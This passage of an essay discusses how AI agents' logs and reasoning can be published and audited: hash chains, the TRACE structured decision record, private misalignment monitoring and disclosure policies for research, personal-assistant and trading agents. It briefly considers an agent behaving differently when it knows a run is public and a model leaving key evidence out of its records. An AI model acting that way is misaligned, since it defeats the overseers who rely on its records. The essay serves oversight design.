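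Hashes also can't show that there is only one log. The society could keep an accurate log in private and publish hashes from a tidier version. Traxia has the same weakness, because it chains together the records of an agent's development but relies on the operator to submit them honestly. An auditor can catch some of this by comparing the log with records that other people keep. For example, if the society's web host recorded an edit to the events page and the log doesn't include that edit, the log is incomplete.

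### Recording decisions in fixed fields

Publishing a chain of thought means publishing whatever the model happened to write. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) instead proposes a structured record with fields for what the agent claimed, what evidence it had, what it tested, what was missing and what it concluded. Its main rule is that an agent must write a record with a verdict before making a lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan.

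Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A forecasting model predicts with high confidence that a plan will work, but its supporting scores suggest that the situation is unfamiliar. In the record, approval is withheld and a drone observation is requested. The software then adds a correction without erasing the original claim, and approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave a real test to future work.

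For the society's agent, a record might list the claim that the talk starts at 7.30, the calendar as evidence, and the speaker's confirmation as missing evidence. Separate fields would make it easier for the society to publish the type of evidence and the verdict but withhold the text of the email. Readers could also count how often the agent went ahead despite missing evidence, which would be hard with free-form reasoning.

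The format doesn't make the contents faithful. If a language model fills in the fields, it can omit the chairman's email from them as easily as from its chain of thought. Chang and Chang compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the plane, and say that its scores measure only whether a record follows their declared policy, so a high score would be a poor reason to trust an agent's judgement.

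### Three agents with different stakes

The right combination depends on whose information the agent handles and what a reader could do with it. The table gives one reasonable arrangement for each of three agents.

| Agent | For everyone | For selected people |
|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Actions, reasoning and memory records after each run | Exact prompts for approved researchers |
| Personal assistant with access to email | Only totals across many users, every few months | Everything available for the owner at once, and relevant entries for an investigator after a complaint |
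| Trading agent | Hashes at once and results every month | All records for an auditor on request |

If the research demonstration uses test accounts and invented documents, it has few secrets to leak, and outsiders learn most from a full record. Its operator should still publish only after each run ends, because readers who follow it live can interfere and spoil the evidence. Until then, only staff can report problems, so someone needs to watch any agent that can contact strangers, and the operator needs to remove or redact its messages to them before release. The operator could also keep a random half of the runs private, tell the agent which runs are public, and compare its behavior in the two groups.

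The personal assistant is at the other extreme. Its owner might consent to publication, but the hundreds of people who write to the owner haven't consented, and redaction would miss some of what they wrote. Delaying publication doesn't do much to protect details of a diagnosis or a family dispute. Even an action log with no names or text could be harmful, since a burglar might infer from a sudden drop in activity that the owner is away.

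The public still has an interest in whether such assistants misbehave, and the provider can report on this without exposing any one person's mail. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks agents privately and can stop them automatically, but warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the system can miss problems. A provider could publish how many assistants it monitored, how many it flagged and how many flags turned out to be real problems. With the owners' permission, an outside evaluator could check a sample to estimate how many problems the system missed.

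A trading agent may handle little personal information, but its plans are worth money. Suppose it plans to buy 10,000 shares at £10 each and has bought 1,000 when its feed reveals the plan. If readers rush to buy and push the price up by 1%, the other 9,000 shares cost £900 more. A fixed delay of a week wouldn't prevent this if the agent needed three weeks to finish buying, so any delay should start only after it has sold the shares. Its reasoning may stay valuable for longer, because rivals could use it to predict later trades.

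The operator could then publish individual trades, but the fund managers in Prat's paper made worse choices when investors could see each trade. An agent could also start making worse choices if its operator adjusted it whenever investors disliked a trade. The operator can avoid most of that pressure by showing investors only the results and giving the trades to an auditor.

Hashes are especially useful here because they can prove that the agent made a prediction before the price moved. But an operator could cheat by keeping 32 logs, one for each possible sequence of weekly rises and falls over five weeks, and revealing only the one that was right every time. To prevent this, the operator should register a single log with the auditor before trading starts, and the auditor should check it against the broker's records.
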